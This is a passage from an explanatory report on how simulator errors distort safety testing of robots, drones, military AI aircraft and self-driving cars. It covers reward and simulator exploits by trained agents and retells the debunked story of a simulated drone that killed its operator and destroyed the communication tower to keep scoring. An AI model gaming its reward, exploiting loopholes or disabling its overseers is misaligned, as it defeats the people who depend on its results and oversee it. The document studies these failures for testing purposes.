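Even a simulator whose errors average zero will exaggerate the worst failures that a search finds. Let $t$ be the true severity of a test case relative to the average test, $e$ the simulator's error, and $s = t + e$ the simulated severity. Suppose $t$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances $\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$.

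Because $t$ and $e$ are independent, the variance of $s$ is $\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2$. The covariance of $e$ with $s$ is just $\sigma_e^2$, since $e$ varies together with its own contribution to $s$ but not with $t$. For normal variables with mean zero, the expected value of one given the other is their covariance divided by the variance of the known one, times its value. So

$$E[e \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

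On average, error accounts for half of the observed severity if the error variance equals the true variance, and a fifth if the error variance is a quarter of the true variance.

For example, suppose severity is how much closer than average a car comes to a pedestrian, and the true value and the error each have a standard deviation of 1 metre. In 1,000 random tests, the worst case would on average look about 4.6 metres closer than average, of which 2.3 metres would be error. In 10 tests, those figures would be about 2.2 and 1.1 metres. A longer search therefore finds cases that are more dangerous but also contain more error.

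The worst cases are still useful. If a collision happens whenever the car comes more than 2 metres closer than average, the worst of the 1,000 cases would have about a two-in-three chance of being a collision on the real car. Engineers should expect that case to be milder on the real car than in the simulator, so a milder result on the track doesn't mean the simulated failure was an artifact.

The formula is only a starting point because it assumes that errors are normally distributed and independent of true severity. Some simulators are accurate most of the time but occasionally very wrong, as with the flying can, and nearly all of their most extreme results may be artifacts. Errors may also be larger in dangerous situations, such as hard braking on a wet road.

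An optimizer that learns from earlier results can do worse than a random search, because it can move towards the conditions in which the simulator is most wrong. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) measured this with a small four-legged robot whose gait depended on two numbers. The best gaits from ten searches covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in ten seconds in simulation, but 411 millimetres on the real robot, about a third as far.

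The team then ran 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot to map the whole range of gaits. The simulator had four separate groups of fast gaits, while the real robot seemed to have only one important group. Many gaits were fast both in the simulator and in reality, but the searches often ended on other gaits.

Mouret and colleagues also optimized gaits for both speed in simulation and how accurately the simulator was likely to reproduce them, which they estimated from about ten trials on the real robot. The resulting gaits covered similar distances in simulation and on the real robot, where they were faster than those from any other method compared. A safety tester could use the same approach to look for severe failures that occur under conditions the simulator handles well.

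### Does the danger disappear with the trick?

Researchers disagree about what an exploit shows. Some think it shows only a flaw in the simulator. No real robot can slide through a corner or surf on a box it is standing on, so they expect the behavior to disappear in the field and think engineers should simply fix the bug. Several of the cases that Lehman and colleagues collected support this view. After Sims fixed the physics errors, his creatures evolved realistic ways of moving. In a video game called NERO, simulated robots learned to wiggle up vertical walls, but after the developers fixed the bug, the robots learned to walk around the walls instead.

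The opposing view is that only the particular trick disappears, while the pressure to use any available loophole remains. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues for this in a newer collection of 26 cases. In one, agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II earned points for damaging the enemy, so they let enemy shields recover and then damaged them again. After the researchers fixed this, agents learned to run out of the area where they had control, and the game's built-in AI took over and won the battle for them. Lehman and colleagues also describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, which put all the atoms in the same place. When physicists ruled that out, the search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law.

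A second exploit after a fix may just mean that the simulator had a second bug. Exploits outside simulation are better evidence of continuing pressure to exploit flaws. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which Bird and Layzell (2002) tried to evolve a circuit that would produce a steady signal, using real electronic parts. The algorithm instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. The experiment used no simulator, and the loophole was in the scoring.

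An agent or a test search can exploit errors in the simulated physics or errors in the score. An exploit of the score can work unchanged in the real world, while an exploit of the physics can't, although the policy may still do something dangerous when it attempts one. *CriticHack* (2026) demonstrates a score exploit by training a robot policy to open a drawer with a reward model, a network that judges from camera images how well a robot has followed an instruction. The policy succeeded more often, by 10.2 percentage points, but it also learned to act on the wrong object more often. The effect reappeared on a physical robot.

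The two sides may also be talking about different things. The pressure to exploit loopholes comes from training and stops when training stops. An agent that learned to cut corners in Habitat doesn't look for new loopholes on a real robot, but just pushes into the wall. The pressure matters in the field if the system keeps learning there, searches through possible plans before acting, or has a general habit of looking for loopholes that it learned in training. Narrow navigation and walking policies provide little evidence of such a habit. The question is more serious for language models, which can recognize a loophole they have never seen before.

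Training an agent to maximize reward doesn't always lead it to exploit the simulator's flaws. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained to play Minecraft that found a glitch that earned it the reward for crafting an item without producing a usable one. A version that had first learned from recordings of good early play didn't adopt the glitch, apparently because it already knew how to craft properly and could earn more reward later by doing so. Whether an agent uses a loophole seems to depend on how easily it can find a legitimate way to score well.

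Mathematics gives some support to the idea that fixing bugs won't remove every exploit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if there are two policies, $A$ and $B$, for which

$$J_{\text{real}}(A) > J_{\text{real}}(B) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{model}}(B) > J_{\text{model}}(A)$$

where $J$ is the total reward a policy can expect. In other words, the model puts some pair of policies in the wrong order. The paper proves that if policies can vary freely, a model that doesn't rank them all exactly as the real world does must put at least one pair in the wrong order, unless it gives every policy the same score. A model can't be safely vague by rating some policies as equal and getting all the others right. But the proof doesn't show that training will find the misordered pair, or that the mistake will be large enough to matter. The paper also derives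 a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before errors above a chosen size become possible.

Three kinds of experiment could help settle the dispute:

- **Repeated repairs.** Researchers fix each exploit, retrain and count how many new ones appear. If exploits soon stop, the simulator had only a few bugs. The seven rounds by Amigo and colleagues had the right design, but a count of exploits after each round would be needed.
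- **A new loophole for a finished policy.** Researchers take one policy that learned to exploit a bug and another that trained without the bug, stop training both, and place them in a setting with a different loophole. If the first uses the new loophole more often, it has learned something more general than one trick.
- **Continued training on the real machine.** If a robot that learns in the real world soon finds loopholes in its score, the pressure is still there without a simulator. The radio circuit is an early example, but one case doesn't show how common this is.

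### How to check for an artifact

An engineer can often find the cause of a suspicious result from an agent or a search before testing on the real machine. These checks are roughly in order of the effort they take.

1. **Inspect the physics log.** The log should record every object's position, speed and contacts at each step. An object that speeds up more than gravity or contact with the robot can explain is a clear warning sign. Video isn't enough, because an error can happen between two camera frames, as it did with the can.
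2. **Replay the run and change one thing.** SimuGuard, the tool introduced in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, repeats a run exactly and then reruns it with one simulation parameter changed. If a failure disappears when the simulator uses shorter time steps, for example, the simulator probably caused it. If the simulator is flaky, the engineer needs to repeat both versions many times.
3. **Reproduce the behavior with a script.** *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests this when a policy discovers something impossible. If a few fixed commands can push a ramp through a wall, the fault is in the simulator. If they can't, the result is less informative, since the exploit may need more precise timing than the script has.
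4. **Run a trusted policy.** Singh ran a policy known to walk well inside 19 versions of the world model. How well it followed its commands there correlated strongly, at about 0.8, with how well policies trained in each version walked in the physics simulator. Prediction error one or eight steps ahead ranked the versions partly backwards. All 19 came from one original model, so this check may work less well on unrelated simulators, and a team with a new robot may not have a trusted policy.
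5. **Add noise.** An exploit that depends on exact timing or position should stop working when small random changes are added. In the Doom experiment, more randomness in the world model led to better scores in the real game, up to a point. But a real danger near a braking threshold can also disappear with a small change, so this check alone can't show that a failure is an artifact. Mouret and colleagues also point out that there is no general method for choosing what to make noisy, or by how much.
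6. **Fix the error, then retrain or search again.** Rerunning the old policy after the fix shows whether its behavior depended on the error. Retraining shows whether the agent now learns the task properly or finds another loophole. For a test search, the equivalent is to run the whole search again, since removing one artifact may simply lead it to the next.

A failure that survives all six checks may still be an artifact of something nobody thought to examine, such as unrealistic scenery. The final check is to try to reproduce it on the real machine. That is reasonable for a humanoid that reaches for a box and grasps empty air, but for something like Feldt's aircraft controller, engineers would have to start by testing the brake alone on a rig.

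## Military systems in simulation and in live tests

All of these checks need a record of what happened in the simulator. The best-known story of a simulated danger in military AI has no such record because nobody ran the simulation.

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone trained in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missiles. He said the drone earned points for each missile it destroyed, but a human operator sometimes told it not to attack, so it killed the operator. When the trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

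The story spread quickly, and Hamilton soon corrected it. According to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone*, he said that he had misspoken, that the drone scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponized AI in this way, in reality or in simulation.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI center, told DefenseScoop that the events couldn't have happened as Hamilton described them. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, was also skeptical but pointed out that programs trained by reinforcement learning do find loopholes in their scoring. One such program learned to pause Tetris just before it would have lost.

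A configuration file would have helped to settle the matter, because the drone could learn this behavior only if the simulator's builders had made certain choices:

- The operator and the tower exist as objects in the simulated world, and the drone can destroy them.
- Destroying either one stops the operator's orders.
- The drone can still attack missiles, and earn points, when it receives no orders.
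- Killing the operator neither ends the run nor costs more points than the drone can gain by it.

The third choice doesn't fit Hamilton's account well, because in it the operator approved attacks by saying yes. If the drone needed that approval, killing the operator would have left it unable to score.

An evaluator who hears of a simulated danger should first check whether anyone actually ran the simulation, and whether its log and configuration still exist. The configuration should include the versions of the policy and the simulator, the scoring rule, the starting conditions and any random seed. The evaluator also needs the total number of runs, since one killing in ten runs is much more worrying than one in ten million. A thought experiment can still suggest a useful test. For example, an engineer could build the drone scenario in a simulator, train a policy in it and see what the policy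 learns.

### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

The Air Force's X-62A, or VISTA, provides much better evidence because AI agents trained in simulation have flown it repeatedly. It is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. A safety pilot on board can switch off the AI. Since 2020, testers have replaced more and more of the simulated parts with real ones.

| Date | Test | Real parts | Simulated parts |
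|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Dogfight contest | AI software | Both aircraft and their weapons |
| December 2022 | First AI flights | AI software, X-62A | Opponents, weapons |
| September 2023 | Dogfights | AI software, X-62A, crewed F-16 | Weapons |
| Fall 2025 | Missile evasion | AI software, X-62A | Missiles |
| April 2026 | Intercepts | AI software, X-62A, crewed target jet, infrared sensor | No weapons used |

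The first three tests were part of Air Combat Evolution, a program that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2019. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper from one of the competing teams, describes the 2020 contest. Each team's agent flew in a detailed simulator that modeled the F-16's motion. In practice rounds, it faced agents supplied by DARPA, other finalists' agents and human fighter pilots. The winning agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in the simulator.

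DARPA had planned to test the agents on smaller aircraft next but went straight to the full-size jet. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 AI flight tests between December 1 and 16, 2022, and Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports more than 17 hours of total flight time. Four developers each flew their own software. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the program manager, Ryan Hefron, reports no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The announcement doesn't specify the differences, so they could have been anything from slightly wider turns to maneuvers the simulator never produced.

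In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16, first only in defensive maneuvers, then in nose-to-nose attacks. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* cites a DARPA video's claim that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight.

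### Closing too aggressively for a gun shot

Shield AI, one of the four developers, published the most specific difference between simulation and live tests. Its *Autonomy for the World* (2025) describes agents that fought millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly strong opponents. The company tested the agents in simulation, then connected to real aircraft hardware, and finally in supervised flight. To qualify for flight, an agent had to win more than 90% of its matches when attacking and lose fewer than 10% when defending. In flight, it had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft.

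During early test flights, pilots found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that sets the aircraft's approach speed based on its distance from the target. Engineers added this rule to the training, and Shield AI reports that later flights were immediately safer and more precise.

There are two possible explanations for this apparent failure to predict the danger. The agent may have approached just as fast in the simulator, where nobody treated it as a danger because the agent was winning. Or it may have approached more slowly there, and errors in the simulated motion or timing caused the difference in flight. The fix fits the first explanation slightly better, because the engineers reportedly changed what the agent learned rather than the simulated aircraft. But a limit on approach speed would also reduce the danger if the simulator were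 wrong. Comparing approach speeds at each distance in simulation and in flight could show which explanation is right.

If the first explanation is right, more accurate physics in the simulator wouldn't have exposed the problem, but a pilot watching the simulated attacks might have. A simulator can reproduce a dangerous maneuver exactly and still record it as a success if success depends only on who won.

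The second explanation is also plausible, because small timing errors matter at these speeds. If 1,200 miles per hour was the combined speed of the two aircraft, the distance between them was shrinking by 1,760 feet per second. An extra delay of 0.2 seconds, as in the earlier braking example, would bring them about 350 feet closer before the agent reacted, which is about a third of the required 1,000-foot separation.

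### The missing counts

The lack of interventions by safety pilots is encouraging, but the public accounts don't give the number of dogfights. Kohler counts 21 test flights in total. Even if all 21 were dogfights without an intervention, the true intervention rate could be as high as about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence.

The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. Such rapid repair is good for development, but it means that a safe flight in one week is weaker evidence about the version flown the next.

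Officials declined to give the AI's record of wins and losses, citing national security. That record wouldn't show how safely the AI flew, since an agent can win by flying dangerously close. A paired test of safety would count how often the same version of the agent broke the altitude and separation limits in the simulator and in the air. No public account includes these counts, so the X-62A flights provide neither a recurrence rate nor a miss rate.

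### Missile evasion and live sensor data

In the fall of 2025, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on a project called Have Remy, in which AI agents flew the X-62A to avoid missiles. Participants told the magazine Aerospace America that engineers first trained the agents in simplified simulators whose conditions varied at random, because an agent that can handle many slightly different simulated aircraft is more likely to handle the real one. The best agents moved on to more detailed simulators, and test pilot students sat in a simulator cockpit to watch the maneuvers they expected to see in flight. At least five agents then flew the aircraft, in about six flights.

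The aircraft mostly behaved as expected, but it sometimes maneuvered in ways that a fighter pilot wouldn't recognize as normal for avoiding a missile. To turn left, the agent once banked right and pushed into negative g, so the crew floated out of their seats. Aerospace America doesn't report whether the agent had done this in the simulator, so it's unclear whether the simulator correctly predicted the strange maneuver. A safety tester would want to investigate if it hadn't, although negative g matters less on an aircraft without a crew.

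Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and "robust" transfer from simulation to flight, but does not give failure counts. The participants were also satisfied that the agents had made the transition. They were not testing whether the AI avoided every missile, which was impossible in some scenarios.

The missiles were simulated during the flights too, so this was a vehicle-in-the-loop test. If the simulated missile turned more slowly than a real one, an agent could escape it both in the simulator and in the air. The two results would match, although a real missile would have hit the aircraft. Agreement in such a test is therefore evidence that the simulated aircraft is accurate, but not that the simulated missile is.

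Lockheed Martin also reports that its engineers could recreate the AI's flight behavior in simulation after the flights, which let them find and fix problems within hours. But as with the reconstructed street in Munich, recreating a result is easier than predicting it. The students also evaluated new monitoring programs that measure how closely an agent's flight matches its simulated performance. Publishing those measurements for each test point would bring the project much closer to a paired test.

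Until recently, the X-62A couldn't test how an agent handles real sensor data. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real-world sensors among the things the aircraft lacked, along with contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and missions other than air-to-air combat. In April 2026 the Air Force tested an agent that used live infrared sensor data to intercept another jet (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). This is an important step because unrealistically clean sensor data caused the misses in the model-car tests.

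Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* attributes the number to the company, which supplied both the sensor and the AI. A success rate can't be calculated without the number of failed attempts, and the announcement doesn't compare the intercepts with simulated ones.

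DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI agents now also fly modified standard F-16s. The next program will use these aircraft to test groups of agents in combat beyond visual range. Pilots remain on board to monitor the AI. Like the X-62A, these F-16s are test aircraft, so their flights can't yet show how an AI-flown fighter behaves in ordinary use.

### A limit that held in the model but not in flight

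*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest published comparison of a model with X-62A flight data. It describes a program that stops an aircraft from leaving its safe operating limits. To test the program, a human pilot deliberately tried to break those limits in 14 scenarios over five flights in September 2024.

The program, Guardrails, contains a small simulator of its own. It repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn. It then blends the pilot's command with the command for that maneuver:

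$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

Here $h$ measures how much safety margin the backup maneuver would leave, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the program takes over. With a large margin, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot has almost full control. When the margin reaches zero, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup maneuver takes over completely.

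For limits on g-force, the program uses a simpler method. It cuts off any command outside the allowed range, in this case 0.2 to 4 g. According to the model, this is enough. The model describes the aircraft's g-force $N$ by

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{u - N}{\tau}$$

where $u$ is the commanded g-force and $\tau$ sets how quickly the aircraft responds. For a constant command, the solution is

$$N(t) = e^{-t/\tau}N(0) + \left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)u$$

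This is a weighted average of the starting value and the command. If neither is above 4 g, the average can't be either, so in the model the aircraft never exceeds the limit.

In flight, the measured g-force exceeded the limits by fractions of a g when the pilot pulled hard on the stick. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to the delay between the command and the aircraft's response. The model also includes a delay, but of a kind that can't cause an overshoot. A model with a second derivative, like the equation for a weight on a damped spring, can overshoot. With a damping ratio of 0.7, for example, a sudden command to go from 1 to 4 g would produce a peak of about 4.14 g. The model failed to predict the overshoot because of the form of its equation, and no choice of $\tau$ could have fixed that.

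The altitude limits held, even though the same model treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. The pilot tried to fly through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then a floor at 18,700 feet, and the program prevented both. One likely reason is that the program keeps recalculating the margin from the aircraft's measured position and motion, which corrects the model's errors before they build up. The g-force limit had no such feedback. An engineer looking for misses might therefore start with protections that rely on a model's prediction without checking it against live measurements.

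An overshoot of a fraction of a g is probably harmless at a 4 g limit. But Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes, so their criterion must have allowed small violations. If the paper had given a tolerance set before the flights, such as a quarter of a g, readers could check whether each scenario succeeded.

### Accreditation for one stated use

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has formal rules for using simulated results in official tests of military systems. Manual 5000.102 (DoD, 2024), which took effect on December 9, 2024, covers simulations that supply official results in place of live data that a test would otherwise require. Verification checks that the program works as its designers intended, and validation checks its results against the real world.

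1. The organization responsible for the test states what the simulator is for and how much uncertainty is acceptable for that purpose.
2. The simulator's manager lists the results to compare with live data and the conditions to vary. The list must also include important conditions that the tests will leave out.
3. Testers collect live data under matching conditions, covering as much of the planned range of use as possible.
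4. Analysts compare the simulated and live results and estimate the uncertainty.
5. The test organization decides whether to accredit the simulator for the stated use and range of conditions.
6. Engineers use new live data to improve the simulator, and the cycle of prediction, live test and improvement continues.

A simulator's accreditation for one use doesn't carry over to others. If DoD accredited a dogfight simulator for estimating how often an agent wins, the accreditation wouldn't cover estimates of how close the agent comes to other aircraft. Those estimates would need their own comparison with flight data. This rule would help with the problem the pilots noticed in Shield AI's agent, but only if somebody had thought to list approach speed or separation among the results to check.

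The manual bars testers from validating a simulator with the data they used to build or adjust it. Kadian and colleagues chose their best Habitat setting in a way that would not have met this standard.

Testers also have to calculate in advance how much live data they need. For example, if a system fails in 5% of cases, 14 independent tests (the number of Guardrails scenarios) would have only a 51% chance of showing at least one failure. For an 80% chance, testers would need 32 tests.

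DoD requires separate estimates of statistical and systematic uncertainty. More test runs reduce statistical uncertainty, which comes from random variation, but not systematic uncertainty, which comes from a constant error.

Suppose 10,000 simulated passes between two aircraft give an average closest approach of 1,300 feet, with a standard deviation of 200 feet. The statistical uncertainty in the average is about 4 feet either way. But if the simulator leaves out a delay that brings the real aircraft 350 feet closer, the true average is 950 feet, below the 1,000-foot minimum. Another million simulated passes would reduce the statistical uncertainty without correcting this error, while a few well-measured flights could reveal it.

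Simulation is most needed when live testing is too dangerous or too large in scale, and these are also the hardest cases. The manual then allows other evidence, such as expert review, comparison with a more detailed simulator, or separate tests of the simulator's parts and the connections between them. Testers can also use well-established physical laws to extend live results to new conditions. They still have to estimate the uncertainty, and a lack of live data may prevent accreditation. Comparison with another simulator is probably the weakest of these substitutes, since both simulators may contain the same error.

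The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees testing of major systems, can make an exception and allow official simulation runs before accreditation. The manual also requires testers to protect any report that reveals a weakness an enemy could exploit. This rule is sensible for weapons, but it distorts the public evidence, because a company can announce that its AI transferred successfully from simulation to flight, while a count of the failures the simulator missed may have to stay secret.

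### The rules for AI leave out reinforcement learning

A second manual, 5000.101, took effect on the same day and covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In it, DoD (2024) applies the general accreditation rules to simulators used in testing AI and adds several requirements:

- Testers evaluate the AI as part of the whole system and together with its human users. They also consider whether compressing or converting the software for different hardware changes its behavior.
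- They keep some test data secret from the developers, and these data include situations unlike those in training.
- They record the versions of the hardware and software in the test environment, and connect the live system to simulated surroundings so that they can explore failures safely.
- Monitoring continues after fielding, with criteria set in advance for when a change in performance requires new tests.

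The first requirement addresses the concern of the engineer who told Song and colleagues that driving models can behave differently after they are converted for the vehicle. The last is there because even a good simulator can become outdated when the system or its surroundings change.

But the manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types until suitable test procedures mature. Shield AI's dogfighting agents learned by reinforcement learning, so the manual would not cover similar agents in a system that DoD buys. The general manual on simulators has no such exclusion and would still apply to simulated results used in the official tests. Breaking Defense reports that James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, told reporters after the 2023 dogfights that there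 was also no route for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

The rule on secret test data would be hard to apply to reinforcement learning without changes. Testers of an image classifier can hold back a set of photographs. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning may have learned to exploit errors in its simulator, and testing it from new starting positions in the same simulator would leave those errors in place. A closer equivalent to the held-back photographs would be a second simulator that the developers never see, with independently written motion and sensor models, plus test flights reserved for the final evaluation.

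## Field failures traced back to the simulator

Most of the studies so far start with a simulated result and check it on a real machine. Engineers can also start with a real failure and ask whether simulation had shown it beforehand and, if not, whether it could have. A simulator can be capable of reproducing a failure that nobody had seen in simulation beforehand. In *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018) give the example of the ExoMars lander, which crashed in October 2016 at a cost of about $350 million. Investigators later recreated the circumstances in a simulator, and the simulated lander crashed too, but by then the result was only useful for explaining the loss.

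### Drone bugs that a simulator could have shown

Timperley and colleagues studied 228 bugs that developers of ArduPilot had fixed by October 2017. ArduPilot is open-source autopilot software that runs on more than a million drones, rovers and other vehicles. The researchers worked out what it would take to trigger each bug. They had expected most of the bugs to be impractical to reproduce in simulation.

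| What the bug needs | Bugs (of 228) |
|---|---|
| Particular physical hardware | 10 |
| Several events at the same time | 13 |
| Particular surroundings, such as wind or a person throwing the plane | 22 |
| Particular settings | 81 |

A bug can appear in more than one row. Even if the first three rows don't overlap, 183 of the bugs (80%) need no special hardware, timing or surroundings. Of the ten that need special hardware, four affect only the drone's lights and sounds.

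The simulator can reproduce bugs that depend on settings, but only if testers happen to choose the right ones. One such bug, caused by a single missing statement in the code, made a command to release the parachute start a motor, but only when the parachute feature was switched on. Another bug took four commands to expose: arm the motors, arm them again, disarm them, and try to arm them once more. ArduPilot's developers already ran simulated flights after every change to the code, but those flights followed a fixed list of commands.

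An earlier study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2017) examined 33 bugs in academic software for outdoor robot navigation. According to a summary by Timperley and colleagues, many of those bugs needed only a crude simulation of the surroundings to appear.

The 80% is not the share of field failures that simulation would have caught, because it's unclear whether many of the ArduPilot bugs were found in the field or in a simulator, and developers who test in simulation will find bugs that appear there. The researchers also judged most cases by reading the code changes and ran the faulty version only in some. The sample is probably biased too, since bugs that nobody can reproduce are hard to fix, and the field failures that are hardest to reproduce may never enter a history of fixed bugs.

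Such histories can also understate danger. *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* examined bug reports for ArduPilot and PX4, another widely used autopilot, and found that mishandled sensor readings were the leading cause of bug-related crashes. When the researchers studied sensor bugs in simulation, they found that the bug reports understated how often these bugs had effects and how serious the effects were.

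A short list of commands can probably expose fewer bugs in more complicated robots. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) analysed 121 bugs in robots built with ROS, a common set of software tools for connecting a robot's parts. The causes included poor synchronization between programs, differences between hardware devices, and surroundings that changed while the robot was working. A simulator can reproduce such bugs only if it models the timing, the devices and the changing surroundings.

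### A weeding robot in real and virtual fields

Oz is a farm robot that weeds between rows of vegetables. Its maker, Naïo, had tested it in five field sessions. A research team separately ran 400 simulated missions without knowing what the field tests had found (Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues, 2019, *Testing an agriculture robot in virtual crop fields*). The researchers and the company then compared the two sets of failures one fault at a time and looked for their causes. *The virtual lands of Oz* reports this work in full.

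| Problem | Field tests | Simulation | Reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad U-turns between rows | Found | Found | |
| Wrong guess at the direction after losing sight of a row | Found | Found | |
| Poor alignment at the start of a row | Found | Found only after the team added a check | The original pass-or-fail rules ignored it |
| Seeing one marker stake as two | Found | Missed | Simulated images were too clean |
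| Skidding past the end of the field | Found | Missed | Simplified contact between wheels and soil |
| Too little space for U-turns | Missed | Found | Field operators didn't measure the turns |
| Late stop after an error | Not seen | False alarm | Bug in the simulator's own scripts |
| Speeding downhill | Not seen | False alarm | Simplified physics |

Simulation revealed three of the five faults already found in the field tests, or two with the original checks. Those three faults caused 20 of the 23 navigation failures recorded in the field notes, and the U-turn fault alone caused 15. Naïo couldn't find a single error behind it and rewrote the whole function.

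The simulator missed two of the failures because of clean sensor data and simplified contact, which also made the simulators inaccurate in the model-car and robot-arm studies. The alignment fault, by contrast, had been present in simulation all along, but the test didn't count it as a failure. The same may have happened with the aggressive approaches by Shield AI's dogfighting agent.

Of the six problems in the table that appeared in simulation, four were real. A ninth problem, not in the table, remained undecided. In two simulated runs, the robot seemed not to notice the end of a row. This didn't happen in any of the five field sessions, but Naïo later saw rare cases of it in real fields. Those sessions, each with an hour or two of actual testing, were too few to rule out a rare failure or to dismiss the simulated one as an artifact. Nobody had diagnosed the cause, so it's unclear whether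 the simulated and real failures were the same fault.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Naïo patched the software between field sessions, so the versions weren't identical. The two teams also couldn't review every simulated failure together. The field tests were supervised trials, in which an operator could stop the robot before a collision, so they don't show what happened on customers' farms.

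### Failures that eighteen months of flying didn't reveal

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes a similar comparison over a longer period for Drone Response, a system that controls several drones at once for search and rescue. Each drone switches between modes, such as flying a planned route, landing, or flying under a human pilot's control. A badly timed switch can go wrong and leave the drone unresponsive to a person trying to take control.

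The researchers froze a copy of the software in January 2024, while the developers went on testing and improving the main version. In July 2025 the researchers searched the frozen copy for failures by running 11,160 simulated flights, varying wind, sensor noise, the timing of commands and other conditions. The search took 248 hours. In all, 77 flights failed, and the researchers grouped them into 11 kinds of failure. The system's lead architect judged that seven were real faults in changing modes and one was a fault in the autopilot. The other three came from a mistake in the researchers' rules for what should happen, not from the simulator.

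In those 18 months the developers had found just one of the seven mode-change faults, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. They had evidently not simulated the commands and timing that trigger the other six.

The researchers then tried six of the seven faults on a real six-rotor drone, and four recurred. These were all three faults that didn't involve a geofence (a virtual boundary that the drone shouldn't cross) and one of the three that did. With only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the recurrence rate is roughly 30% to 90%. The team left out the seventh fault because it depended on GPS noise that they couldn't control outdoors. They also skipped the autopilot fault because testing it might have crashed the drone.

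The developers had missed at least three of the four faults that recurred, despite hundreds of flights. An engineer who looked only at the flight records would have concluded that these simulated failures were false alarms. The faults were real, but they occurred only after a particular command at a particular moment, which a pilot might not give until there was an emergency.

In both the farm-robot and drone studies, most of the simulated faults that engineers could diagnose or test were real. This is some evidence against the common view among roboticists that faults found in simulation are unlikely to occur in the field. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), the report of a 2023 workshop, gives the reality gap as a reason for that view. The view may hold better for faults in vision or contact than for faults in a program's logic.

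### Waymo's simulated contacts

Self-driving companies have much larger field records, but when a human driver takes over to prevent a crash, no one can observe whether the crash would have happened. Waymo therefore simulates what would have happened if the human hadn't intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports these simulated results together with the real crashes from 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it with a trained operator behind the wheel. It lists 47 contacts with vehicles, people or objects, including very minor ones. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 occurred only in simulation.

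The simulation starts from the recorded positions and movements of everything around the car at the moment the human took over. The simulator then generates both the car's movements and everyone else's reactions. According to VentureBeat's *Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 18 accidents over 20 months*, Waymo concedes that this can't predict exactly what would have happened, but considers it more realistic than a fully invented scene because everything up to the takeover is real.

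None of the 29 simulated contacts can be checked individually, because the human intervened before the situation could continue. A later record of driving without anyone behind the wheel might help check the total. In *Safety Performance of the Waymo Rider-Only Automated Driving System*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues report 20 contacts in the first million such miles. Nobody reported an injury, nine contacts caused no damage, and only two were comparable to the police-reported, tow-away crashes in a national database.

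| Driving record | Contacts per million miles |
|---|---|
| With operators, actual contacts only | 3.0 |
| With operators, actual and simulated contacts | 7.7 |
| Without anyone behind the wheel, actual contacts | 20 |

The driverless rate is about 2.6 times the combined rate from the earlier study, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The driverless miles included parts of California as well as Arizona, and Waymo had changed its software in the meantime, so the higher rate does not show that the simulation missed many of the contacts that the human operators had prevented. Even if the earlier study predicted the contact rate in Phoenix perfectly, its prediction could be wrong for busier streets elsewhere. The two records would be comparable only if they covered the same software on the same kinds of road and used the same rule for what counts as a contact.

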